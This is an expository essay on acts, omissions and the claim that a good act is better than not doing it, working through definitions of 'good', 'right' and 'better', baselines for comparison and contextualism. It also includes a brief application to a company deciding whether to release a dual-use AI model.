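# Is a good act better than not doing it? Acts, omissions and the release of dangerous systems

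## The claim and the terms needed to test it

In moral philosophy, an act is something a person does, and an omission is a person's not doing something they could have done. Philosophers have long argued about how the two compare. Suppose a man who cannot swim falls into a harbour, and a woman on the quay throws him a rope and pulls him out. Most people would call her act good, and would find it odd to ask whether it was also better than not throwing the rope. The general claim behind that reaction is that a good act is better than not doing it.

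The claim matters especially to consequentialists, who hold that the moral standing of what people do depends only on consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reports that their best-known forerunners, the classic utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, thought an act right if and only if it brings about more good, after subtracting the bad, than any other act open to the agent at the time. Leaving the rope on the quay has consequences too, so a consequentialist can judge throwing it and not throwing it by the same standard. Many critics reject this shared standard because they think doing harm is worse than allowing it.

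People who discuss cases like the harbour easily run together three claims:

- (A) A good act is better than its omission.
- (B) A right act is better than its omission.
- (C) An act that is better than its omission is right, so that omitting it is wrong.

All three claims seem true in the rope example, so it does little to tell them apart. Suppose a commuter drops five pounds into a street musician's hat. Many people would call the gift good, and better than walking past, but wouldn't think the commuters who walked past did anything wrong. They accept A in this case but reject C.

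In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross gave utilitarians a case that tests claim B. In it, breaking a promise would create slightly more happiness overall than keeping it, but Ross thought that one should still keep it. Anyone who agrees with Ross, and also grants that the extra happiness makes breaking the promise better, must reject B. A defender of B can answer that a kept promise is itself good, so keeping it may be better. Pettit (2018), in *Three Mistakes about Doing Good (and Bad)*, argues for counting such goods among the effects of what people do.

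Whether claim A is true depends on what "good" means. People who call the throw good are usually thinking of its results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example of this kind of reasoning: helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, meeting their needs is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure, and the reasons eventually stop at something that is good for its own sake. None of these reasons involves a comparison with what would have happened without the help. Pettit also cautions that the features that make an act good may make it good only in a certain respect, without making it better than the alternatives. Some philosophers connect the two by defining "good" in terms of "better", and whether A is true depends largely on whether that definition is legitimate.

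Claims B and C connect value with duty. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore defined a duty as the action that will cause more good to exist in the universe than any possible alternative, and a right action as one that will not cause less good than any alternative. If he was correct, a duty is by definition better than its omission.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) recounts that Bertrand Russell soon objected. If "ought" meant "will produce the most good", then saying that we ought to do what will produce the most good would mean only that what will produce the most good will produce the most good. Moore came to treat "ought" and "good" as separate concepts, though he still believed that right acts are always the ones that most promote the good. Ross made a related complaint in his lecture *The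 Nature of Rightness and Obligation*, that a plain man who says it is right to keep promises is not necessarily thinking of total consequences at all. On Moore's later view, a person can fully understand B and C and still deny them, so anyone who holds them needs to argue for them.

### Options, acts, omissions and outcomes

An option is one of the things an agent can do in a situation, including doing nothing. On Pettit's account, the options in a choice exclude one another and together cover every possibility. Each is also up to the agent, meaning that it will normally come about if the agent wishes it. A footballer taking a penalty therefore chooses where to shoot, but not whether to score, since that also depends on the goalkeeper and on luck. In the harbour, throwing the rope is one of the woman's options, and saving the man is the result she hopes for.

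Pettit uses "act" only for the particular event that realises an option, and one act can have many descriptions. If someone lets go of a rope, so that a weight drops and damages a wooden floor, "letting go", "dropping the weight" and "damaging the floor" all describe the same act. Anyone asking whether that act was better than its omission therefore has to count the damage to the floor.

Forgetting to buy milk on the way home is an omission, and so is choosing to leave a chocolate in the box. The forgetful shopper is unaware of not buying the milk, whereas the person who refrains from the chocolate intends not to take it. Clarke's *Negative Agency* discusses both cases and lists the ability and the opportunity to act among the conditions for each. A bystander who cannot swim and has no rope does not omit to rescue anyone. Clarke uses "omission" more narrowly than this report does. According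 to a review of his book *Omissions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that a person generally omits to do something only if some norm, standard or ideal calls for doing it. Although the narrower sense may well fit ordinary speech better, the wider one is safer for testing the three claims, because the narrower one already assumes that something called for the act, and C is partly a claim about when something does.

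The outcome of an option is everything that will happen in the world if the agent takes it. Vallentyne (2006) gives a deliberately far-fetched example in *Consequentialism*. Someone helps a child with her homework, the child grows up to be President of the United States and averts a nuclear war, and as a result an island still exists a thousand years later. The island's survival is part of the outcome of helping with the homework.

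Omissions also have outcomes in this sense. In one of Clarke's examples, a patient dies without a needed injection while the doctor who should have given it is dining in a restaurant. Philosophers disagree about whether an absence of action can cause a death. But an outcome is only what happens if the agent takes an option, so the outcome of the doctor's staying away includes the death whether or not staying away caused it.

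Act-consequentialism is the view that an act's moral standing depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the outcomes of the other options. An act-consequentialist with a sick neighbour will compare the world in which she drives him to hospital with those in which she calls an ambulance or stays in bed. If she has promised to drive him, the promise counts only through the difference it makes to how good those worlds are.

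Act-consequentialists differ on what an act should be compared with. The classic utilitarian definition compares it with every other available act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a version that is almost the same as claim C, which it traces to J. J. C. Smart and Fred Feldman. This version compares the whole world that results from an act with the whole world that results from not doing it, and counts the act as right if the first world is better.

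### Right, permissible and obligatory

An act is permissible if doing it is not wrong, and obligatory if not doing it is wrong. Returning a borrowed car at the agreed time is obligatory. Returning it with more charge than it had when you borrowed it is permissible, and so is returning it without the extra charge.

Deontic logic, the branch of logic that deals with duty and permission, puts these relations exactly. Write O(x) for "x is obligatory" and ¬ for "not". In the traditional scheme, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) presents it, the other notions follow from that one:

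- x is permissible if leaving it undone is not obligatory: ¬O(¬x).
- x is impermissible, or wrong, if leaving it undone is obligatory: O(¬x).
- x is optional if neither doing it nor leaving it undone is obligatory: ¬O(x) and ¬O(¬x).

As long as obligations never conflict, every act is either obligatory, optional or wrong, and never more than one of these.

"The right thing to do" sometimes means the thing one must do, but a right act is sometimes merely one that is not wrong. Vallentyne uses "right" in the weaker sense and gives an example of acts that are right but not obligatory. An agent has three possible actions, which affect three people. The first produces 90 units of wellbeing in total, the second also produces 90 but distributes them differently, and the third produces 30. If an act is permissible whenever no alternative has a better outcome, the first two are both permissible and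 neither is obligatory, though the agent must do one of them.

The meaning of claim B depends on the sense of "right". Let V(x) be the value of the outcome of doing x, and let O(x) mean that x is obligatory. In the strong sense, B means that if O(x), then V(x) > V(¬x). In the weak sense, B means that every permissible act, even putting on the left shoe before the right, has a better outcome than its omission. Claim C has only the strong reading, because it adds that omitting the act is wrong. It means that if V(x) > V(¬x), then O(x). All these formulas assume that V(¬x) has a definite value. But in Vallentyne's example, an agent who does not take the first action might produce 90 units or 30, depending on what the agent does instead.

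Some consequentialists would not use O at all. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, most see consequentialism as a theory of which acts are permissible, while others see it only as a theory of which acts are morally better than others. For the second group, once we know whether throwing the rope was better, there is no further question about duty.

### Actual results and expected results

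So far "the outcome" has meant what actually happens, but people have to choose before they know what that will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Alice, who buys a bus ticket for a runaway teenager asking for money to get home. The bus has a freak accident, and the teenager dies. If the rightness of an act depends on its actual results, Alice acted wrongly. Some utilitarians accept this but add that nobody should blame her, since she meant well and could not have foreseen the crash. Others conclude from the case that acts should be judged by what the agent could have expected.

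The usual measure of what an agent could expect is expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Reducing Suffering's *Instrumental judgment and expectational consequentialism* gives an example. A doctor can use a procedure that causes ten minutes of pain for certain, or another that causes no pain nine times in ten and twenty minutes of pain one time in ten. The expected pain of the second is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, so it is the better choice. The doctor chooses it, but the patient turns out to be the one in ten who suffers twenty minutes of pain. A sensible doctor would still have chosen the second procedure, even though the first would have had a better result.

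Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, discusses a harder case from Frank Jackson. Jill, a physician, has a patient with a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of two other drugs would cure the patient completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose, for illustration, that a cure is worth 10, relief 8 and death −1,000. Each of the two uncertain drugs then has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, against roughly 8 for the safe one. Nearly everyone thinks Jill should prescribe the safe drug. Yet the safe drug is certainly the wrong choice by the standard of actual results, because one of the other two would have done better, and Jill knows this when she prescribes it.

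Mason calls people who judge an act by its actual results objectivists, and those who judge it by what it would be rational to choose given the agent's unavoidable ignorance prospectivists. She sides with the prospectivists, though she does not think Jill's case proves them right. Feldman, for example, considered a case with the same structure and insisted that the right act is still the one that would in fact be best. Objectivists can also say they offer a standard of rightness and not a method for making decisions, just as the laws of physics govern a golf ball's flight even though golfers do not calculate with them before each shot.

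Prospectivists have to say whose expectations count. A father who fed his children a hamburger without noticing it was rotten did not foresee that they would fall ill, but he easily could have. He did wrong if foreseeable results matter, but not if only foreseen results do. Mason's standard is what a reasonable person would believe in the circumstances, and by that standard the father would have done wrong.

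The distinction also affects claim A. Suppose the rope snaps and the man drowns, just as he would have if the woman had done nothing. Judged by actual results, throwing the rope was no better than not throwing it. Most people would still call the throw good, and they can keep A only by comparing what she could expect from throwing with what she could expect from doing nothing.

### Holding back a dangerous system

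A company that has built a dangerous system has to make the same comparisons with far more at stake. An AI model might help chemists find new medicines and also help a poisoner. If the company releases it, some people may die who would otherwise have lived. Withholding it is an omission that also has an outcome, since some patients may go without a drug the model would have helped to find.

If C is true and releasing the model would be even slightly better than withholding it, then withholding it is wrong. If C is false, release might be better without being a duty. The comparison may change if harm that the company does counts for more than harm that it allows. The company is in the same position as the penalty taker, because it can choose to release the model with certain safeguards but cannot choose that no one will misuse it.

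A company also has to decide whether to release a system before it knows the results. Mason imagines a driver who speeds through a junction at night to get home and send an email that could save many people a lot of money. There is a small chance of a fatal crash, but no other car is coming. The driver may have done the right thing judged by actual results, but may have been reckless judged by what a reasonable person would have expected. The same is true of a company whose risky release ends without disaster. Even someone who cares only about actual results cannot fully settle the matter afterwards, because observers can see what followed from the option the company took but can only estimate what would have followed from the other.

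## Whether a good act is better than its omission by definition

The quickest way to establish claim A, that a good act is better than its omission, is to define "good" so that the claim follows. Albert Brogan did this in *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919). He thought that every value judgment is fundamentally a judgment that one thing is better than another. With only "good" and "bad", we can rank a good thing above a bad one, but we can rank two good things only by calling one "more good", which Brogan regarded as another way of saying "better". He therefore started with "better" and used it to define the other two terms. To call a thing good means that its existence is better than its non-existence, and to call it bad means that its non-existence is better.

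The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the definition in symbols. Let p be a statement such as "the woman throws the rope", let ¬p be its negation, and let ≻ mean "is better than". Then:

- p is good if and only if p ≻ ¬p.

Here ¬p is the woman's omission, so calling the throw good just means that it is better than not throwing. Claim A is then true by definition, like the claim that vixens are female. So is its converse, that every act better than its omission is good.

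Brogan was mainly interested in comparing things apart from their effects. A thrown rope is worth very little on its own. But he also allowed comparing two things together with their effects, and this is the comparison that matters for consequentialists. They compare everything that happens if the woman throws the rope with everything that happens if she does not.

### When the omission is terrible

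Brogan also assumed that every negative fact, meaning a fact that something does not exist or happen, is neither good nor bad in itself. He promised to prove this in a later article. Meanwhile he asked his readers whether they ever judged a fact such as "no one likes B" to be bad in itself, and not only in its effects. The assumption makes his definition look natural. If every omission is worth zero, an act better than its omission is worth more than zero, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by "good".

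The assumption is harder to defend in Clarke's example of a doctor who dines in a restaurant while a patient dies for lack of an injection. Brogan could answer that this omission is terrible only because of its effects. But anyone who judges acts by their outcomes has to count those effects, which make the omission worth far less than zero.

An act can be better than its omission and still be bad if the omission is terrible. Imagine a gunman orders a hostage to break another hostage's arm, and will kill both hostages if he refuses. Suppose the broken arm is worth −10 and the two deaths −1,000. Breaking the arm is much better than refusing, so it is good on Brogan's definition. Many people would call it justified, and some would call it right, but "good" seems the wrong word. Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) gives a milder example in *Detaching Betterness From Value*, where burning your thumb is better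 than burning your whole hand but is still bad.

Roderick Chisholm and Ernest Sosa made the general objection in 1966 that something can be better than its negation without being good. For example, it is better that nobody in a village has toothache than that somebody does. But nobody has toothache in an uninhabited village either, and such a village doesn't seem to contain anything good for that reason.

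Brogan could reply that the absence of toothache is a negative fact, and that he meant his definition of "good" only for positive ones. He would then need a way to tell the two apart, but keeping a secret is the same as not telling it, and fasting is the same as not eating. Logic also treats p as equivalent to ¬¬p, so "The woman throws the rope" is equivalent to "it is not the case that she does not throw it", which looks like a negative fact. If equivalent statements have the same value and every negative fact is neutral, then everything is neutral.

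### Better than something indifferent

Chisholm and Sosa proposed a different definition. Zimmerman (1983), in *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs*, sets it out in steps. Two states of affairs have the same value, written p ~ q, if neither is better than the other. A state is indifferent if it has the same value as its negation. It makes no difference, for example, whether the number of pebbles on a beach is odd or even. Then:

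- p is good if and only if there is some q such that p ≻ q and q ~ ¬q.
- p is bad if and only if there is some q such that q ≻ p and q ~ ¬q.

A state is good if it is better than some indifferent state, and bad if it is worse than some indifferent state. This definition handles both awkward cases. Breaking the hostage's arm is bad because it is worse than an indifferent state, such as there being an even number of pebbles, even though refusing would be worse. The absence of toothache is not good because it is no better than there being an even number of pebbles.

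But claim A no longer follows from the meaning of "good". Suppose a nurse spends a free hour reading to a lonely patient, which is worth 5. If she had not, she would have walked down the ward and noticed that another patient was in danger, which would have been worth 100. Reading is good because it is better than something indifferent, yet its omission would have been better. Claim A would follow if we added the principle that whatever is better than an indifferent state is also better than its own negation. This principle is plausible for something like pleasure considered on its own, since the absence of pleasure is hardly good. But the nurse's case shows that it fails for acts considered together with their effects.

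Zimmerman found a gap in these definitions. They allow that no state has the same value as its negation, in which case nothing would be good or bad, so he added the assumption that at least one indifferent state exists. He also disliked the consequence that every state must then be good, bad or neutral. Smith's being pleased at Jones's pain is arguably bad, and Smith's being pleased at something harmless is good. Zimmerman thought the bare fact that Smith is pleased was neither good, bad nor neutral until someone filled in the details. The same goes for many descriptions of acts. "The doctor gives an injection" could describe a cure or a murder, and nobody can say whether it is better than its omission without knowing what is in the syringe.

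The nurse also makes trouble for Brogan. On his definition her reading is bad, because its omission is better, while breaking the hostage's arm is good. Yet reading to the patient is worth 5 and breaking the arm is worth −10. Hansson (1991), in *Norms and Values*, states a condition that excludes such results, citing his own *Defining "good" and "bad" in terms of "better"* (1990). He calls it positivity. Let ≽ mean "is at least as good as":

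- If p is good and q ≽ p, then q is good.

Anyone who wants to keep as much of Brogan's definition as this condition allows will arrive at the following:

- p is good if and only if, for every q, if q ≽ p then q ≻ ¬q.

In words, p is good if everything at least as good as p is better than its own negation. Claim A is again true by definition, since p is at least as good as itself, but its converse is not. Breaking the arm no longer counts as good, because reading to the patient is better than breaking the arm but worse than not reading to them.

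This repair has implausible implications if we apply it to acts and their outcomes. Suppose a surgeon saves two patients when she would otherwise have saved five. Saving two has a better outcome than pulling one man out of a harbour, but it is worse than its omission. The repaired definition therefore implies that rescuing the man is not good, because of what an unrelated surgeon did. The definition is much more plausible for things considered apart from their effects.

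Erik Carlson's *'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2014) tries to define "good" in terms of "better" without ruling out any reasonable theory of value by definition. Gustafsson's *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* (2016) argues that the attempt fails and that Carlson's definitions have the same fault as earlier ones. Zimmerman's gap illustrates the fault. A theory could hold that pleasure is good and pain is bad, but that every state is at least slightly better or worse than its negation. This theory may be false, but it seems odd to call it a contradiction, as Chisholm and Sosa's definition does by making nothing good unless some state is indifferent. That would mean the theory's defenders don't understand the word "good".

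Rønnow-Rasmussen questions whether one thing can be better than another only if there is something good or bad in at least one of them. He imagines a state of affairs that has no value, and someone who thinks any change from it would be better unless it led to something bad. He is inclined to think that the change need not produce anything good, though he does not claim to have settled the matter. A natural reply is that anyone who wants change that much must find something bad in things staying as they are, even if it is only boredom. If Rønnow-Rasmussen is right, we could learn that an act is better than its omission without learning that there is anything good or bad in either.

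### Good burglars and good acts

All these definitions depend on the assumption that a fact or a state of affairs can simply be good. Peter Geach denied this in *Good and Evil* (1956). If you can see that a distant object is red, and a keen-sighted but colour-blind friend can see that it is a car, the two of you can work out that it is a red car. You could not work out that it is a good car by one of you seeing that it is good and the other that it is a car. A big flea is not a big animal, and Geach thought that "good", like "big", has no definite sense until we know which noun it goes with.

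Some nouns are too general to set a standard for "good". In Geach's example, being murdered was bad for Caesar as a living creature but good for him if he wanted to be worshipped as a god, and his murderers may have acted well or badly in killing him. But Geach thought it senseless to ask whether the murder was a good or bad *event*. If he was right, the same objection applies to Brogan's talk of good facts, since "fact" seems no more informative than "event".

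Geach's point also limits claim A. A good forgery deceives people, and the world may well be better without it. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke is not necessarily a good human act. The claim therefore has to concern acts that are good *as human acts*, and Geach left open the standard for judging them. One possible standard is the motive. According to Geach, Ross distinguished the morally good action from the right act, so giving money to a beggar to win praise might be right without being morally good. If a good motive makes an act good, claim A is false, because a neighbour who kindly gives a sick child the wrong medicine does something good in this sense that would have been better left undone.

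Consequentialists can accept much of this and still compare outcomes. Geach allowed that a special context may give an empty noun a definite sense. Ranking outcomes by how much wellbeing they contain supplies such a context and makes "a better outcome" as clear as "a better car", though consequentialists still have to defend the ranking.

### Defining "right"

Geach noticed that people speak of *a* good chess move but of *the* right move. A player may have several good moves, and calling one of them the right move suggests a comparison with every other available move. Moore defined "duty" entirely by this kind of comparison.

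In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, Moore argues that calling an action our absolute duty means that the whole world will be better if we do it than if we do anything else. He reaches this by elimination, starting from the claim that such an action is unique in respect of value. This cannot mean that the action is the only valuable thing in the world, or the most valuable, because the same would have to be true of every other duty. Moore concluded that the end always justifies the means. If he was right, claim B is true by definition, at least for obligatory acts.

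The weak point is the premise that a duty must be unique *in value*. If Ross's plain man promised last week to return a book on Friday, he may think it his duty to return it because he promised, and in Ross's view that can be reason enough. Broad (1914) had already remarked in *Doctrine of Consequences in Ethics* that Moore was consistent with his own definition, but that this did not show he meant what other people mean by "rightness".

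Moore soon gave the definition up. Hurka (2003) reports in *Moore in the Middle* that by *Ethics* (1912), Moore treated the connection between right and good as synthetic, meaning that it does not follow from the meanings of the words. Similarly, "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" might apply to exactly the same creatures, but the phrases differ in meaning. Sidgwick had anticipated Russell's objection. According to Hurka, he pointed out that defining "right" in terms of pleasure would have turned Bentham's substantive claim into a tautology.

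Without the definition, Moore needed another reason to believe that our duty is always to do what has the best results. He thought it self-evident that knowingly making the world worse than it would otherwise have been is always wrong. Brogan thought a nearly identical principle was beyond question. Ross did question it, as his promise case shows, and an appeal to self-evidence carries little weight against a careful person who does not find the principle evident. Hurka also mentions a difficulty that William Frankena raised. If "ought" is no part of what "good" means, Moore has to explain how something's being good can imply that anyone ought to do anything.

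The best-known test for definitions of this kind is Moore's own open question argument. If someone defines "right" as "maximizes pleasure", we can still sensibly ask whether an act that we know maximizes pleasure is right. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can wonder whether a particular vixen is female. Moore used the argument mainly on "good", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it applies equally well to "right", "ought" and "duty".

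The same test can be applied to claim B. Someone can agree that keeping a promise is right and still sensibly ask whether keeping it is better than breaking it. Ross and his opponents understood this question well enough to disagree about the answer. That is good evidence that B is not true by definition in ordinary English. It is not proof, because people can also sensibly wonder whether a first cousin's child is a first cousin once removed, although the answer follows from the meanings of the words. The test is also more controversial when the proposed definition contains evaluative words such as "better", as Brogan's does.

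Other philosophers have linked duty and value more directly. Hansson reports that Robert Hartman held "John ought to read *Ivanhoe*" to be equivalent to saying that it is better for John to read it than to read something else, or than not to read it. On the second reading, where the comparison is with not reading it, claim B is true by definition, and so is claim C, that we must do any act that is better than its omission.

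Hansson rejects equating "ought" with "good", "best" or any other word that satisfies positivity. Suppose you ought to pay a debt to Adam. Sending the money with John is at least as good as paying the debt in general, because how the money gets there is morally irrelevant. If "ought" satisfied positivity, you would be obliged to send it with John, but you aren't, since you could take it yourself.

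Hansson suggests, as a rough approximation, that an act ought to be done if and only if it is *bad not to do it*. The consequences for claim B depend on which definition of "bad" we use. In Brogan's sense, an omission is bad just when the act is better, so B and C would both hold. In Chisholm and Sosa's sense, a bad omission is worse than something indifferent, and the act might be worse still. Hansson does not offer the approximation as a definition of "ought". He thinks that "ought" guides action in a way that "bad" does not, so the two can apply to the same acts but cannot have the same meaning. The approximation also has exceptions. Chisholm and Sosa mention lingering at a restaurant table when you know that others are waiting, which is arguably bad but not wrong.

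### Better outcomes and better actions

If the definitions fail, why do so many people feel that a right act simply must be better than the alternative? Hurley (2017), in *Why Consequentialism's "Compelling Idea" Is Not*, offers an explanation. Many consequentialists start from the thought that it can never be wrong to do what is best, and ask their critics to explain how anyone could deny it. Hurley replies that the thought runs together two different claims:

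- It is always morally permissible to do what brings about the best outcome.
- It is always morally permissible to do what it is best to do.

"Best" in the first claim ranks outcomes. In the second it ranks actions by the reasons for doing them. People often use the word in the second way. Philosophers describe a weak-willed person as someone who judges one action better but does another, and a person can make that judgment without ranking states of the world. It would also be odd to tell someone, "You shouldn't have done that, though you had conclusive reasons to do it."

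Hurley thinks that only the claim about actions is intuitively compelling. In one of his examples, if I lie to you, two other people will tell the truth instead of telling equally damaging lies. One lie may be a better outcome than two. Most people nevertheless think that I must not lie to you, and that the other two are responsible for their own lies. This judgment conflicts with the claim about outcomes but not with the claim about actions, since I may have better reasons not to lie than to lie.

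The same ambiguity affects claim B. When Ross said that one should keep a promise even though breaking it would produce slightly more happiness, he could have added that keeping it was the better thing *to do*. On this reading, B is hard to deny, since we naturally suppose that the best reasons support what we ought to do. It is not quite trivial, because some people think that morality can demand one thing when a person's reasons as a whole favour another. A father might have the best reasons overall to lie to the police for his daughter and still be morally obliged to tell the truth. But this reading of B doesn't support consequentialism, because it leaves open whether the best reasons always favour the best outcome.

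Consequentialists have two main replies. They can argue that reasons for action do come from the value of outcomes, so that the two claims coincide. Hurley accepts that this would close the gap, but points out that it requires a whole theory of reasons that many of their critics reject. They can also rank outcomes differently for each agent, so that an outcome in which I lie is worse *relative to me* than one in which two strangers lie. This fits the common verdict on lying, but Hurley doubts that anyone who hasn't already accepted an outcome-centred theory would find such a ranking intuitive. On his account, I think it "best" not to lie because of the reasons I have, and consequentialists add the special ranking only afterwards to match that judgment.

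### What follows from which definition

The table shows what each definition settles merely by the meanings of the words.

| Definition | True by definition | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A good act is better than its omission (Brogan) | A and its converse | Whether the act is better than neutral; B and C |
| A good act is better than something indifferent (Chisholm and Sosa) | That good acts are better than something neutral | A, B and C |
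| Everything at least as good as a good act is better than its own omission (Brogan's test with Hansson's positivity) | A, but not its converse | B and C |
| A duty produces more good than any alternative (Moore in 1903) | B, for obligatory acts | C, because a third option may be better still |
| An act ought to be done if it is better than not doing it (one reading of Hartman) | B and C | A |

No one can work out what to do from any of these definitions. Suppose Moore had kept the word "duty" for whatever produces the most good. The man who promised to return the book could accept that usage. Returning it on Friday would then not be his "duty" if some other use of the afternoon would make the world very slightly better, but he would still have to decide whether to break his promise.

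## Working out what "not doing it" means

Brogan's definition and claim C, that an act is right if it is better than its omission, both compare an act with not doing it. But an agent with more than two options has several ways of not doing an act, and these can have different outcomes, as in Vallentyne's example of three possible actions.

Suppose Priya has four options for a free Saturday. She can mend a neighbour's leaking roof, which is worth 6 (act A). She can open the food bank, which is worth 10 because it will otherwise stay shut (act B). She can visit her brother, which is worth −4 because they will quarrel (act C). Or she can do nothing and stay in bed, which is worth 0. She mends the roof. Whether that was better than not mending it depends on the baseline, the alternative we compare the act with.

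| Baseline | Value of the baseline | Mending the roof (worth 6) is |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 6 better |
| The best alternative | 10 | 4 worse |
| What Priya would otherwise have done | 0, 10 or −4 | 6 better, 4 worse or 10 better |
| An average of the alternatives, weighted by their chances | 2.2 | 3.8 better |

We can use the weighted average when we don't know what Priya would have done instead. Suppose the chances are 0.5 that she would have stayed in bed, 0.3 that she would have opened the food bank and 0.2 that she would have visited her brother. The average is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × (−4) = 2.2. None of the three alternatives has a value of 2.2, but the figure is a reasonable estimate of the good that everyone else missed out on because she spent Saturday on her neighbour's roof.

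The average depends on how likely each alternative was. Suppose Priya would never visit her brother, and the chance that she would have opened the food bank is p. The average is then 10p, and mending the roof falls below it once p is more than 0.6. Two people can therefore agree about what every option is worth and still disagree about whether Priya did something good. The one who thinks she is more public-spirited will give the food bank a higher chance, and so will judge mending the roof less favorably.

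### Norcross's case against good acts

Alastair Norcross, himself a consequentialist, argued in *Good and bad actions* (1997) that consequentialists cannot define a good act by choosing one of these baselines. He thinks we can judge an act only as better or worse than its possible alternatives and, strictly speaking, cannot even judge one person's act to be better than another person's.

He set out the argument again in *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility* (2008), where he first argues against judging an act by comparing the world after it with the world before it. Imagine a world with only two people, one of whom is dying in growing pain. The other can slow the growth of the pain with drugs but cannot stop it. After she gives him the best drugs available, he is in more pain than before, so the world is worse than it was. But she has plainly done nothing bad, because he would have suffered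 more without the drugs.

On one account, an act is good if the world would have been worse without it. Norcross tests this with a woman who can press any one of ten buttons, numbered 0 to 9. Each button kills the number of people marked on it, and if she presses no button, ten people die. All the buttons are equally easy to press. She hates people and is tempted to let all ten die, but she presses 9 because killing nine people would involve her more personally. She never considers any other button. If she had not pressed 9, she would have pressed nothing, and ten people would have died instead of nine. Pressing 9 was therefore good by this standard, a conclusion hardly anyone would accept.

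Comparing her act with the best alternative gives a more sensible verdict, since she could have pressed 0 and killed nobody. But this baseline fails in another of Norcross's cases. A rescuer can bring ten people out of a burning building one at a time, but every trip is exhausting and dangerous. She stops after nine, burned and worn out, although she could have gone back for the tenth. Her rescue of nine people counts as bad on this baseline, because rescuing all ten would have been better.

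Complete inaction is a better baseline for the fire, because all ten people would have died if the rescuer had done nothing. Norcross tests this baseline with a larger set of buttons, in a case that *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) quotes. There is one victim and a hundred buttons, numbered 0 to 99. If nobody presses a button, the victim will suffer excruciating agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, 98 reduces it slightly more, and so on down to 0, which prevents it entirely. An agent who presses 99 leaves the victim better off than if she had done nothing, but Norcross thinks she has obviously harmed him.

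Another possible baseline is the agent's absence. Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, shows that absence can differ from inaction. The example adds a second person, who leaves on seeing the agent at the controls but would otherwise have pressed 0. The victim would have suffered slightly more if the agent had been there and done nothing, but would not have suffered if she had been absent. The choice between these baselines matters whenever someone else would act in the agent's place.

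The weighted average has the same problem. The woman with ten buttons would certainly have pressed nothing if she had not pressed 9, so the average is ten deaths, and pressing 9 still counts as good. In general, the worse the things an agent might otherwise have done, the better the agent's actual behaviour looks. Eggleston makes this point about comparing an act with the most similar possible situation in which the agent does not do it. A violent basketball coach who chokes someone would count as benefiting her if, before taking anger-management classes, he would have attacked her more savagely.

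Eggleston nevertheless defends inaction and absence as baselines. According to Norcross, Eggleston accepts that pressing 99 benefits the victim, but adds that the agent deserves little credit for it and had strong reasons to press another button. Norcross replies that this makes the benefit irrelevant. Once we know that pressing 99 was her second-worst option and that pressing 0 was just as easy, he argues, learning that she technically helped the victim does not improve our opinion of her choice.

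Norcross is right that someone deciding which button to press needs only the ranking. But people ask about harm for other reasons too. Eggleston mentions tort law, in which courts decide whether one person must compensate another. A court needs to know whether an act harmed someone, and a ranking of a hundred and one options does not settle that until the court chooses a baseline.

In judging all these cases, we seem to compare what people do with what we could reasonably expect of them. We expect someone to press 0 because it is easy, but a tenth trip into a fire is a great deal to ask, so we don't expect that. This is a problem for consequentialists, because we can't use the values of the outcomes to work out what it is reasonable to expect.

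### Letting the conversation decide

In *Contextualism for consequentialists*, Norcross (2005) takes these expectations into account. On this later view, an act is good if it is better than the *appropriate* alternative, which depends partly on the conversation in which people discuss the act. "Good" then works rather like "here", which refers to different places depending on where the speaker is. Norcross concludes that goodness is no more a property of acts themselves than "hereness" is a property of places.

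Norcross illustrates the view with the Texan businessman Ross Perot. Suppose Perot gives $1,000 to help homeless people in Dallas. That sounds good, because we naturally compare it with leaving the money in the bank. Now suppose he had meant to spend the money on finishing a dam for a drought-stricken village in Somalia. Because he changed his mind, the dam takes another month to finish, and twenty children die of dehydration. People who have just been discussing the dam will probably compare the gift with finishing it and call the gift bad, while people who have been discussing the months in which Perot gave nothing will probably call it good. Norcross thinks both groups can be right, because they make different comparisons.

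The same applies to harm. Suppose a father writes a will leaving his son half his estate. Without the will, the son would have inherited everything, but he has behaved so badly that he deserves nothing. It may be true to say that the will harmed him when the conversation is about his plans for the whole estate, and true to say that it benefited him when the conversation is about his behaviour.

Eggleston finds this hard to accept because it allows someone who knew all the facts to say, "Yesterday I called the act harmful, and what I said was true, but the act was not harmful." Norcross replies that a traveller who truly says in Denver that an accident happened "here" can truly say in Boston that it did not happen here. He adds that people once thought the standards of politeness were universal, and many now accept that "polite" refers to different standards in different conversations. These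 examples show that Eggleston's sentence could make sense, but not that "harm" works like "here" or "polite". Two relatives arguing about whether the will harmed the son usually think they disagree, and would be surprised to learn that they were both right.

Talking about an alternative is also not enough to make it the appropriate one for comparison. Norcross shows this with some comic-book fans who wish that their friend Ben had Spider-Man's powers. Ben arrives late because he drove through heavy traffic to help his grandmother, who had fallen. His friends say he harmed her, since she would have spent less time on the floor if he had swung there between the buildings. Norcross suggests excluding alternatives that the agent cannot take. This rules out swinging between buildings, but it does not rule out pressing nothing in the case of the hundred buttons, because the agent can do that. For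 that case, Norcross relies on the moral concerns of the people talking. He finds it hard to imagine a conversation in which they would accept suffering that was so easy to prevent. But sadists might accept it, and his view seems to imply that they could then truthfully call pressing 99 good.

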